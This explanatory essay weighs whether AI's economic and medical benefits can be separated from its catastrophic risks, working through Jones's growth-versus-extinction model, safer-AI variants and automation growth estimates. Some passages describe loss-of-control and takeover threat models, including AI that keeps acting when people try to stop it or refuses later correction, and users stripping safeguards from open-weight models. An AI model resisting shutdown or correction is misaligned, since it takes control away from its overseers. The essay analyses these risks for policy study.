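# Whether AI's Growth Benefits and Catastrophic Risks Come as One Package

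## What it means to say that AI's benefits and dangers come together

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make people much richer and healthier, and it could also cause a catastrophe. Much of the writing on the subject treats these two prospects as one choice, in which society either accepts some chance of disaster or forgoes great wealth and cures for disease. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks under what conditions society should continue or stop rapid progress in AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient who must weigh a dangerous operation against a disease that will otherwise kill him.

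A benefit is *bundled* with a risk when people cannot, in practice, have the benefit without the risk. The simplest models of Jones and Bostrom assume that AI's benefits and dangers are bundled.

Bostrom's simplest model shows how much depends on that assumption. It compares launching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 more years to live. If the launch succeeds, they have about 1,400, because new medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch has probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is when *x* is below about 97%. That figure is the *risk cutoff*, the highest probability of extinction at which using the technology is still the better choice in the model.

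Now add a safer kind of AI that carries no extinction risk and gives people *L* years. The cutoff becomes 1 − *L*/1,400. If *L* is 100 years, the cutoff is still 93%. If *L* is 700, it drops to 50%. With a smaller prize the safer option counts for more: if superintelligence would add only 20 years, a case that Bostrom also considers, the cutoff starts at 33%, and a safe alternative that adds 10 years cuts it to 17%. So it isn't enough to show that a safer option exists. The share of the benefit that it delivers matters at least as much. (Bostrom's later models relax the choice in a different way, by letting the launch wait while safety research continues.)

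### Narrow and general, tool and agent

*Narrow AI*, also called specialised AI, works in only one domain. An example is a program that looks for tumours in mammograms. *General AI* performs well across most cognitive tasks, including ones nobody specifically built it for. ChatGPT is a familiar example.

The line between narrow and general AI is less clear than the examples suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, classes the biology model AlphaFold 3 as "general-purpose" because it predicts the structures of many kinds of molecules and researchers can adapt it to many tasks. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, lists AlphaFold as narrow. It is narrow by the definition above, since its skill is limited to molecular biology, but a law that exempted "narrow" systems would cover different models depending on which definition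 the drafters used.

*Tool AI* answers or computes when asked and takes no actions of its own. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI* page, his example was Google Maps, which plots a route for a person to drive. An *agent* pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using the internet. An assistant that searches for flights, fills in the forms and pays for the tickets is an agent.

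*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy and generality as separate dimensions, alongside efficacy and the complexity of a system's goals. People often confuse the two, as if narrow systems were always tools and general systems always agents. Three of the systems the paper profiles, together with AlphaFold, cover all four combinations of narrow or general and tool or agent.

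| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | AlphaFold: predicts the shape of a molecule, then stops | Waymo's robotaxi: drives through a city, and does nothing else |
| **General** | ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot: answers on almost any subject | Claude 3.5 with tool use: reads a computer screen, moves the cursor and clicks |

These are positions on a scale, and the two language models are old ones that make clear examples. Some cells are also closer together than others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the newer agents as large general models plus *scaffolding*, which is added software that supplies memory, tools and a way to plan. A developer with a general chatbot therefore already has most of a general agent. No comparable addition turns AlphaFold into a general system.

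Aguirre's essay uses "tool AI" more loosely, to mean any system that people can reliably control, including some limited agents. A claim that tool AI can deliver some benefit may therefore be about systems that take actions.

*Automation* means that a machine does a task in place of a person, and *augmentation* means that it helps a person do the task better. A robotaxi automates driving, while satellite navigation augments the driver. The same model can often do either, and the employer decides which.

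*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or worse, such as from a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic. *Existential risk* is the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as from a large enough asteroid strike.

### Four reasons why a benefit and a risk might be inseparable

The most familiar reason is that the same capability produces both benefits and dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that systems that write working code also help create malware, and that systems that summarise scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. A critic of proposals to ban superintelligence argues in the magazine Persuasion that AI that could design a deadly virus could also design the vaccine, so a ban would prevent both.

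Examples like these show that the two uses resemble each other, but not that it is impossible to allow one and block the other. Testing that requires removing the ability, or blocking the dangerous requests, and measuring how much useful work is lost along with the harmful work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect blocking inside the model to work poorly, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. If they are right, those defences may be able to limit the danger while preserving the benefit, even if the two can't be separated within the model.

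Sometimes the benefits can be separated from the dangers, but only by giving up too much of the benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that requiring a person to approve every action an AI system takes would, in most settings, remove much of the gain from automation, and that either the reviewer would end up approving actions without properly checking them or the firm would lose to a less careful rival. Aguirre, who wants to forgo the most powerful systems, concedes in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, that cures for all diseases would then take longer, and calls this "a real cost". Measuring such losses requires trials with working professionals, productivity figures and estimates of delay, because laboratory tests of the model can't show how large they are. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, which gives a sense of how much delay could matter,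 but only the deaths that the faster route would have prevented count as a loss from delay.

Even when engineers can separate AI's benefits from its dangers, competition can keep them together. A company or government may build a dangerous version even though a safe one exists, works well and costs little. The evidence on this concerns people and institutions: how many actors could build the dangerous version, whether others would notice, what penalty would follow and whether the safer product sells. The historical record is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor note that American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants all went through races to the bottom on safety, which ended once regulation made firms bear the costs of their carelessness. They add that among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo outlasted more aggressive rivals such as Cruise. But they give social media as a case where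 safety lost out, because the harm was hard to trace to the product. Regulators also usually learn from early accidents, and with a catastrophe they might not get the chance.

The last reason is spillover, where the safe version supplies knowledge or components that make the dangerous version easy to build. Examples include the chatbot that becomes an agent with some added software, and models with *open weights*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers add *safeguards* to models, such as refusal training, filters on requests and limits on who has access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can strip safeguards more easily from open-weight models than from others, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. How well the separation holds depends on how much work remains once the safe version is public. The separation means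 little if that work takes an afternoon and a few hundred dollars, but it may hold for decades if the work takes a national laboratory.

Rebutting one of these reasons does not rebut the others. Even if a filter perfectly separated good requests from bad ones, for example, a competitor might not install it.

### Why correlation is not enough

Jones writes that the possibilities of great benefit and existential risk "are correlated", because AI is most likely to threaten human survival in a world where it could also transform living standards. That is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than saying the two can't be separated. Rainy years bring both good harvests and floods, for example, but a farmer can build a levee to keep out the flood without giving up the harvest.

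Growth and danger can be correlated across possible worlds without being bundled, because bundling depends on what people can do in whichever world they get. As a hypothetical example, suppose that AI has an even chance of proving very powerful. If it does, the economy grows at 10% a year and the chance of catastrophe is 10%; if it doesn't, growth is 2% and there is no added danger. Growth and danger are perfectly correlated. Now suppose that in the powerful case a safeguard lowers the chance of catastrophe to 1% and growth to 9%. The correlation is still perfect, because the faster-growing world is still the more dangerous one, but people have kept most of the growth and removed nine tenths of the danger.

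### What each kind of catastrophe requires

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks by origin, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. To judge whether these risks can be separated from AI's benefits, it is more useful to sort them by the capabilities they require.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This requires an agent that can act, keep acting when people try to stop it, and perform well in enough areas to obtain whatever it needs, such as money or computers. A chess program can beat every human but, as Aguirre says, will generally only play chess. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, so removing any one of them helps. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will keep growing and instead want to stop capable systems from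 acquiring power, through limited permissions, monitoring and automatic shut-offs.

However, keeping AI from becoming a general agent would not necessarily keep progress slow. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, Eric Drexler argues that automated AI research could set off runaway improvement without a general agent.

Misuse requires much less of the AI system, because a person supplies the goal and carries out the plan. The system only has to supply the knowledge or design that the person was missing. A tool can do that, and so can a narrow system if its one domain is dangerous, such as virus design.

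For an accident to happen, people must connect a system to something important, where its errors can spread faster than anyone can correct them. Automated trading programs, which are narrow agents, are thought to have contributed to the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010. The crash wasn't a catastrophe, but it shows that errors can spread this way without general AI.

AI could lead to war even if no one uses it, because a government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage may attack first. A sufficiently useful AI tool could create that fear as well as an AI agent could. For power to become concentrated, a few people only need to own AI systems that replace everyone else's labour and make their consent unnecessary. Reliably obedient systems make this danger worse because their owners no longer need staff to cooperate.

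A remedy for one of these kinds of risk may not address the others. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, promotes tool AI as "offering the specific benefits of advanced AI, without the catastrophic risks". Tool AI could avoid the risk of loss of control, but it would not in general remove the risks of misuse, war or concentration of power. Aguirre is more careful in *Engineering the future*, where he says that society can "maybe" manage powerful tools and lists help with chemical weapons among the problems that would remain.

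### The main positions, and the questions for each case

Aguirre argues that society can have AI's benefits without its worst dangers by building controllable tools and not building artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means autonomous systems that match or exceed top human experts at nearly everything. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark agrees, calling AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" in Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposes building systems that explain and predict but pursue no goals.

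Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", like electricity. They expect its effects to take decades to arrive and think people can control it without drastic measures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* later defends that view and argues for distributing defences across society, because attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading rely on a single chokepoint. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project reply that advanced AI will spread quickly and that control will fail unless the systems also share human aims.

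Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Bostrom replies that, for people alive today, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that, contrary to the usual view of the trade-off, faster technological progress across all sectors can lower the total chance of catastrophe. Civilisation spends less time at each dangerous stage, they argue, and richer societies will pay more for safety. They allow exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where the acceleration itself adds to the danger.

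*Differential technology development* is the policy of speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, such as by funding vaccine production ahead of tools that could design new viruses. It changes the order in which technologies arrive but leaves the overall pace open. It works only where the technologies can be developed separately, and it is particularly vulnerable to spillover, because research on the protective technology may also produce most of what is needed for the dangerous one.

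Deciding between these positions in general is probably hopeless, since a benefit may be bundled with danger in one field and free of it in another. The same five questions apply to a mammogram reader, a software agent or a nuclear reactor:

1. Which capability produces the benefit?
2. Which capability produces the danger, and which kind of catastrophe could it cause?
3. What could separate them: a different design, a safeguard, a limit on access, a law or a delay?
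4. How much of the benefit does the separation cost, and who bears that cost?
5. How does the separation fail, whether through a technical workaround, a competitor who ignores it or a safe component that someone turns to dangerous use?

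## Jones's model of growth against extinction, with a safer option added

*The A.I. Dilemma* reduces the choice between growth and extinction risk to one formula, which makes its model useful for testing how much the bundling assumption matters. Jones circulated the paper in 2023, and American Economic Review: Insights published it in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

Jones pairs the benefit with the danger because both could come from the same highly capable AI. Growth comes from new ideas, and the supply of capable researchers limits how fast ideas arrive. AI that could do research would lift that limit because anyone can run a million copies of a program, as Jones explains in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Many AI researchers fear that people could not control an AI that capable. His model therefore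 contains a single AI technology that brings fast growth, perhaps medicine, and a chance of extinction, and society takes all of it or none.

### How the model works

An imaginary *social planner*, who wants the greatest total welfare for everyone alive now and later, chooses between two futures. Without AI, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*₀ and people die at a rate *m*₀. With AI, the rates are *g*ₐ and *m*ₐ, but there is a probability δ that everyone dies on the day of the launch. If *U*(*g*, *m*) stands for total welfare, and extinction counts as zero, the planner uses the AI when

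*U*(*g*₀, *m*₀) < (1 − δ) × *U*(*g*ₐ, *m*ₐ)

The risk cutoff is the value of δ that makes the two sides equal:

risk cutoff = 1 − *U*(*g*₀, *m*₀) / *U*(*g*ₐ, *m*ₐ)

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's utility, without limit. When it is 2, a person who consumes *c* times today's average American consumption gets 7 − 1/*c* units of utility a year, which is 6 at today's average and can never exceed 7.

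Jones chooses the ceiling of 7 to match the value that Americans put on their lives. A typical estimate is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

With these numbers, making everyone infinitely rich would raise their yearly utility by only a sixth. Doubling their lifespans would add as many years as they live now, each worth at least as much as a year today. Jones says longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk because both concern whether people are alive, whereas extra wealth can raise utility only up to a limit.

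For the world without AI, he assumes 2% growth and a death rate of 1% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years. He also discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births. With risk aversion of 2, welfare is then proportional to

*U*(*g*, *m*) = 7/(0.01 + *m*) − 1/(0.01 + *m* + *g*)

The first term is the welfare of a population that always lives at the ceiling. The second is the shortfall from the ceiling, which shrinks faster when consumption grows faster.

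Without AI, *U* is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10% but leaves the death rate at 1%, *U* is 341.7 and the risk cutoff is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate to 0.5%, so that people live 200 years on average, *U* is 458.0 and the cutoff rises to 29.0%. Faster growth would barely raise the cutoff further. Even if AI halved the death rate and delivered infinite consumption on its first day, the cutoff would be 30.4%.

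Jones justifies the medical gain by saying that any AI able to raise growth to 10% would surely also produce innovations that reduce mortality. However, his examples of AI already at work (protein folding, drug discovery and image evaluation) come largely from specialised systems. They show that AI can help medicine, but not that this help must come from the same AI that speeds up the whole economy.

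### Replacing "no AI" with a safer AI

The calculation that follows is not in Jones's paper. It keeps his formula, his parameter values and his risky AI, with 10% growth and half the death rate. The only change is to what society gets if it declines the risky AI. Suppose that a safer AI exists which carries no extinction risk and delivers the whole medical gain, but leaves growth at 2%. Then:

- Safer AI: 7/0.015 − 1/0.035 = 466.7 − 28.6 = 438.1
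- Risky AI: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0
- Risk cutoff: 1 − 438.1/458.0 = 4.3%

The cutoff falls from 29.0% to 4.3%. Both options now include the medicine, so the planner would be risking extinction only to raise growth from 2% to 10%. For each other version of the safer AI, the cutoff is 1 minus the ratio of its welfare in the table to 458.0.

| What society gets if it declines the risky AI | Growth | Death rate | Welfare | Risk cutoff |
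|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 1% | 325.0 | 29.0% |
| Safer AI with some extra growth, no medicine | 4% | 1% | 333.3 | 27.2% |
| Safer AI with all the extra growth, no medicine | 10% | 1% | 341.7 | 25.4% |
| Safer AI with half the mortality gain | 2% | 0.75% | 373.3 | 18.5% |
| Safer AI with the whole mortality gain | 2% | 0.5% | 438.1 | 4.3% |
| The same, with a 1% extinction risk of its own | 2% | 0.5% | 433.7 | 5.3% |

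So in this model, a safer AI lowers the cutoff mainly by reducing mortality. A safer AI that matched the risky one's growth but didn't reduce mortality would lower the cutoff by less than four percentage points. One that added no growth but delivered half the risky AI's reduction in mortality would lower it by more than ten.

The safer AI provides half the fall in mortality but only a third of the extra century of life, because life expectancy at a death rate of 0.75% is 133 years. If it provided half of the extra century, the cutoff would be about 14%.

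The result is sensitive to risk aversion. The next table repeats the main comparison for other values of risk aversion, with the ceiling reset each time so that a year of life is still worth six years of consumption. Jones calculated three of the four cutoffs for the comparison with no AI. The other cutoffs in the table come from the same formula.

| Risk aversion | Cutoff against no AI | Cutoff against a safer AI with the same medicine |
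|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 57.2% | 40.3% |
| 1.5 | 33.7% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 29.0% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 26.5% | 1.6% |

When risk aversion is close to 1, growth alone is valuable enough to justify a very large risk of extinction, and adding a safer source of medicine lowers the acceptable risk much less than it does at higher values. Most estimates of risk aversion are higher, though. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts the measured value at about 1.5. At that value, the safer AI still removes more than two thirds of the risk that the planner would accept.

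Adding a safer option makes the most difference for people who care most about the distant future. Jones considers a planner who barely discounts the future, and an AI that halves the death rate and immediately brings infinite consumption. With risk aversion of 2, this planner would accept up to a 91% chance of extinction, because longer lives add so much welfare over so many generations. If a safer AI could provide the same medical benefits and 2% growth, the cutoff would drop to about 0.35%, because the planner would be risking an immense future only for extra consumption.

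### What the exercise takes for granted

The formula assumes that a safer AI exists and calculates what it would be worth. Judging whether specialised systems could come close to halving the death rate requires evidence from drug development and clinical trials. The risky AI's contribution is just as speculative. Jones chose 10% growth, five times the American average of the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and his later work on weak links gives reasons to expect less.

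The model assumes all the medicine arrives at once. If the safer AI delivered the same medicine 20 years later than the risky one, with 2% growth and a 1% death rate in the meantime, the cutoff would be about 12% rather than 4.3%. Bostrom's paper on timing covers such delays in much more detail.

The exercise also assumes that building the safer AI does not lead anyone to build the risky one. If choosing the safer AI leaves some chance that a rival launches the risky AI anyway, with the same benefits and the same extinction risk, the cutoff does not change. Society is less likely to get the outcome it chose, but the safer AI remains the better choice whenever it was before.

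The cutoff does change if the rival is more careless than society would have been, because choosing the safer AI then carries its own risk of extinction. If that risk is 10%, the cutoff rises from 4.3% to 13.9%. If it is above about 26%, having no AI would be better than having the safer one, assuming society can still choose to have none.

Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and part of the apparent medical benefit is the welfare of additional people. When harsimony tries several other treatments of population, the cutoffs range from 8% to 52%, compared with about 30% under Jones's. These alternatives are rough (the 8% comes from a formula in which, at today's population size, extra people barely count), but they show that the 29.0% figure is sensitive to how people are counted. The comparison with a safer AI is less sensitive,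 because two AIs that deliver the same medicine lead to populations of the same size.

In SIEPR's article, Jones cautions that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. He also acknowledges in his paper that the model leaves out spending on safety, which might lower the risk. In that case, it could be best to wait until the risk stops falling before applying the formula. The model's planner also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people would judge extinction to be worse, which would lower all the cutoffs.

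### Growth without AI, and pauses

In a simpler model in Jones's paper, society chooses how long to use AI. Each year of use brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction, a risk figure that Jones calls "completely made up". Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth to the risk. A year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. With risk aversion of 1, its value reaches ten only once consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, society stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If AI is twice as dangerous, the ratio is five, which is below the initial value of six, so society should never use AI.

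In this model the economy doesn't grow while the AI is off, which overstates the benefit of using it. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension* (2024) lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI and spreads the extinction risk over the years of use. In one of his cases the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer uses the AI at all. In the other cases the change is modest, especially where AI brings very fast growth, because people who are already rich gain little from another 2%.

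Houlden then adds a pause for safety research. He assumes that AI would bring 30% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, and that a six-month pause would cut the annual risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves welfare only if two conditions hold. Extra consumption must keep much of its value as people get richer, and either the planner must discount the future lightly or the pause must cut the risk to 0.9%. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%. When either condition fails, it reduces welfare because it postpones the growth. In his example of such a case, the loss is about 0.4%.

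Houlden also lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the risk falling every year. If it falls by about 10% a year, a five-year pause takes the annual risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause takes it to 0.27%. He originally found that many planners should not pause at all. In August 2025 he added a correction explaining that his program had picked the best answer among nearby ones rather than searching for the best overall. With the code corrected, a pause is worthwhile in some cases where he had reported none. He left the old table in place, so the pause lengths it lists as zero are unreliable.

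Pausing helps in this model only because Houlden assumes that the risk falls while society waits. He acknowledges that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless someone uses the time to work on safety. The model also includes no new medicine during the pause. If safer systems kept improving health, waiting would do less harm than he calculates.

### A safe branch that adds nothing

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a wider range of possibilities. *Transformative AI*, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, may never arrive. If it does, it may take over the important decisions. Its goals may then not match human welfare, and even if they match at first, it may not accept correction later. Extinction can therefore come decades after the takeover, or the danger can build up gradually as the economy grows.

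For their main estimates, they assume risk aversion of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth after a takeover. With these values, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, which is the fraction 0.0028 mislabeled as a percentage.) If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts the AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If the danger keeps rising with consumption, the planner never accepts the AI in their main version of that case.

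These figures are far stricter than Jones's, largely because Growiec and Prettner place a much higher value on life. Their published tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. With risk aversion of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Jones's figure is more credible because it matches estimates of the value of life, so the 0.28% deserves less weight than the paper gives it.

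The planner can also pay to remove the danger. Even with risk aversion of 1, which makes growth more attractive, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In an economy growing at 30% a year, that is equivalent to setting consumption back by about seven years. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports Jones's later estimate that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on averting catastrophic risk from AI.

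The scenario most relevant to the bundling question is one in which transformative AI arrives but does not take over. Growiec and Prettner say that this world would have no extinction risk from AI takeover and would grow faster than a world without transformative AI. In their calculations, however, they assign both worlds the same 1.75% growth and no new medicine, so the safer option is worth no more than having no transformative AI.

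If the world without a takeover grew at 5% a year, their tables imply that the acceptable risk would fall from 0.28% to about 0.17%, and at 10% growth it would fall to about 0.1%. They would reply that growth of 20% or 30% requires a takeover, because slow decisions by managers, officials and generals would hold back an otherwise automated economy.

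## Whether very fast growth requires automating nearly every task

In Jones's extinction model, the risky AI brings growth of 10% a year, and Growiec and Prettner assume 30%. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that includes electrification, antibiotics and the computer. A *growth explosion*, in which growth keeps accelerating far above that rate, would be new. If AI can cause one only by doing nearly everything people do, that part of the benefit requires general AI, but specialised systems might deliver it if automating a few well-chosen tasks is enough.

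In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much of past American growth came from automation and use that estimate to simulate the future. The figures below come from their March 2026 draft. Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change, and some already have.

### How one task limits the others

In the model, producing anything requires a fixed set of tasks. A farm, for example, has to till the soil, plant the seed and harvest the crop. A person or a machine can do each task, and the farm uses whichever is cheaper. But one task can't replace another, so a farm can't make up for an unharvested crop by tilling more.

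Economists measure how easily one thing can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. If tilling becomes 1% cheaper relative to harvesting, and farms respond by using 0.3% more tilling relative to harvesting, σ is 0.3. When σ is below one, every task is a *weak link*, meaning that output depends on it and plenty of other inputs cannot replace it. Even unlimited output of one task then leaves total output finite. When σ is one or more, unlimited output of a single task is enough to make total output unlimited.

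Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, based partly on what businesses pay for computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This is consistent with a σ below one, where buyers don't expand their use of computing fast enough to offset the fall in its price. Published estimates of how easily machines replace workers range from about 0.3 to 0.7, but these are upper limits on σ because they include the effect of machines taking over new tasks.

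Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the basic argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), which treated AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation. As Jones (2025) summarises it, they followed the economist William Baumol in arguing that growth depends on what is essential but hard to improve. They noted that growth could explode if AI took over every task in both production and research. Their model assumed a pace of automation, and its machines never got better at a task. Jones and Tonetti let machines improve and estimate the pace of automation from history.

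### How much of past growth came from automation

The accounting starts from growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that doesn't come from adding workers and machines. In American private business it averaged 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023.

To measure automation's part in this, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over. Official statistics don't show this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. The resulting estimates are that machines did a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

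When machines take over a task, its workers can move to the tasks that remain, and output per worker rises even if no one gets better at their work. With σ at 0.3, this effect adds 1.7%/0.7, or about 2.4% a year. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year, so everything else, including any improvement in the workers themselves, contributed about −0.1%. This calculation assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex calculation, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

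Better machines must then account for the rest of productivity growth:

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Here 0.35 is the share of income that goes to machines and other capital, and 3.6% is how much faster machines improve at their tasks each year than people do at theirs.

How much growth to credit to automation depends on how its contribution is defined. When a firm switches from a worker to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. To capture that gain, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. They find that at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared, because the improving machines would have done only the same third of tasks, while the other two thirds limited output.

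This percentage is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. It was 134% in January, when Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. If machines took over tasks at half the rate that ChatGPT estimated, their yearly advantage over people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method could no longer show that automation mattered much. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times.

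### What unlimited output of some tasks is worth

Suppose that AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and that those tasks now account for a share *s* of the economy's costs. They stop holding output back, so output depends only on the tasks that remain. If nothing changes in those other tasks, total output is multiplied by

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 1/2, this simplifies to 1/(1 − *s*).

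| Share of the economy that becomes free and unlimited | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 100% | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

The first two rows are Jones and Tonetti's examples. Unlimited software would raise output by about 2% when σ is 1/2, and by less than 1% at their preferred σ. For cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker can do with a computer, they report a gain of 18% when σ is 0.3, though the exact figure is 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of the economy's inputs and output rises by 19%. That matches the third column, so Jones appears to have lowered σ to 0.2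 since the March draft.

Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. When σ is 1/2, automating the first half of the economy adds as much as today's output, while going from 90% to 99% automation adds 90 times today's output. When σ is 0.2, the step from 90% to 99% still accounts for almost two thirds of the total gain from automating 99%.

The formula understates the gain from partial automation, though, because it treats displaced workers as idle. Suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work and everyone who did it moves into the remaining jobs, doubling the labour there. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by 48% rather than 19%. The 48% is an upper estimate for the short run, since an accountant needs time to become a good electrician. Both gains are one-off. Spread over ten years, 19% adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth and 48% adds about four, after which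 growth returns to its old rate unless something else changes.

### Two simulated futures

Automation could also speed up research, which would bring better machines and more automation. Jones and Tonetti build this loop into their simulations, where research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, and new ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, whose productivity at a given task rises by 0.5% a year.

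In the first simulated future, AI continues the historical pattern of American business. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

| | AI continues the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
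| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

"Infinite" income means that growth in the model accelerates without limit. A real economy would run short of land, energy or something else first.

The loop also has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the model, research spending has to grow by 3% for every 1% growth in the stock of ideas. Growth therefore explodes if 1% more ideas raises income, and research spending with it, by more than 3%. In the first future, the parameters imply an eventual rise of about 2.9%, so growth would climb very slowly towards 19% a year and level off there. In the second, the rise is about 6.2%, so growth explodes, but only after about 40 years, because people remain necessary for some tasks until then.

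These results assume that the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes in both futures. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the first future, these three paths look almost identical for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from growth figures over that period which one the economy was on.

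Later versions show somewhat faster growth. In slides that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the second future reaches 13%. According to a July post on the blog Bayesian Investor, it reaches that rate in 2040.

The model's equations also give the rate of automation needed for a given rate of growth. As long as machines' share of income is steady, growth is roughly 0.5% plus the yearly rate of automation divided by 1 − σ. With σ at 0.3, growth of 10% requires machines to take over 6.7% of the remaining human tasks every year, which would leave people with about half of their present tasks after a decade. Growth of 30% requires 21% a year and would leave about an eighth. The historical rate of automation is 1.7% a year, and even in the computer industry it was only about 4%.

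A decade of 10% growth does not require automating nearly every task. A decade of 30% growth comes close to requiring it, and growth that accelerates forever does require it.

### Which part of the growth needs general AI

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades: calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class. Engineers could in principle build a separate system for each job, but there are thousands of them, each a small part of the economy, and many involve situations that nobody planned for. In practice, automating almost all of them probably takes general AI that can act in the physical world. Such an AI would also have the breadth and autonomy that loss of control requires, and its owners would no longer need other people's labour. If the model is right, a growth explosion would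 come with both dangers.

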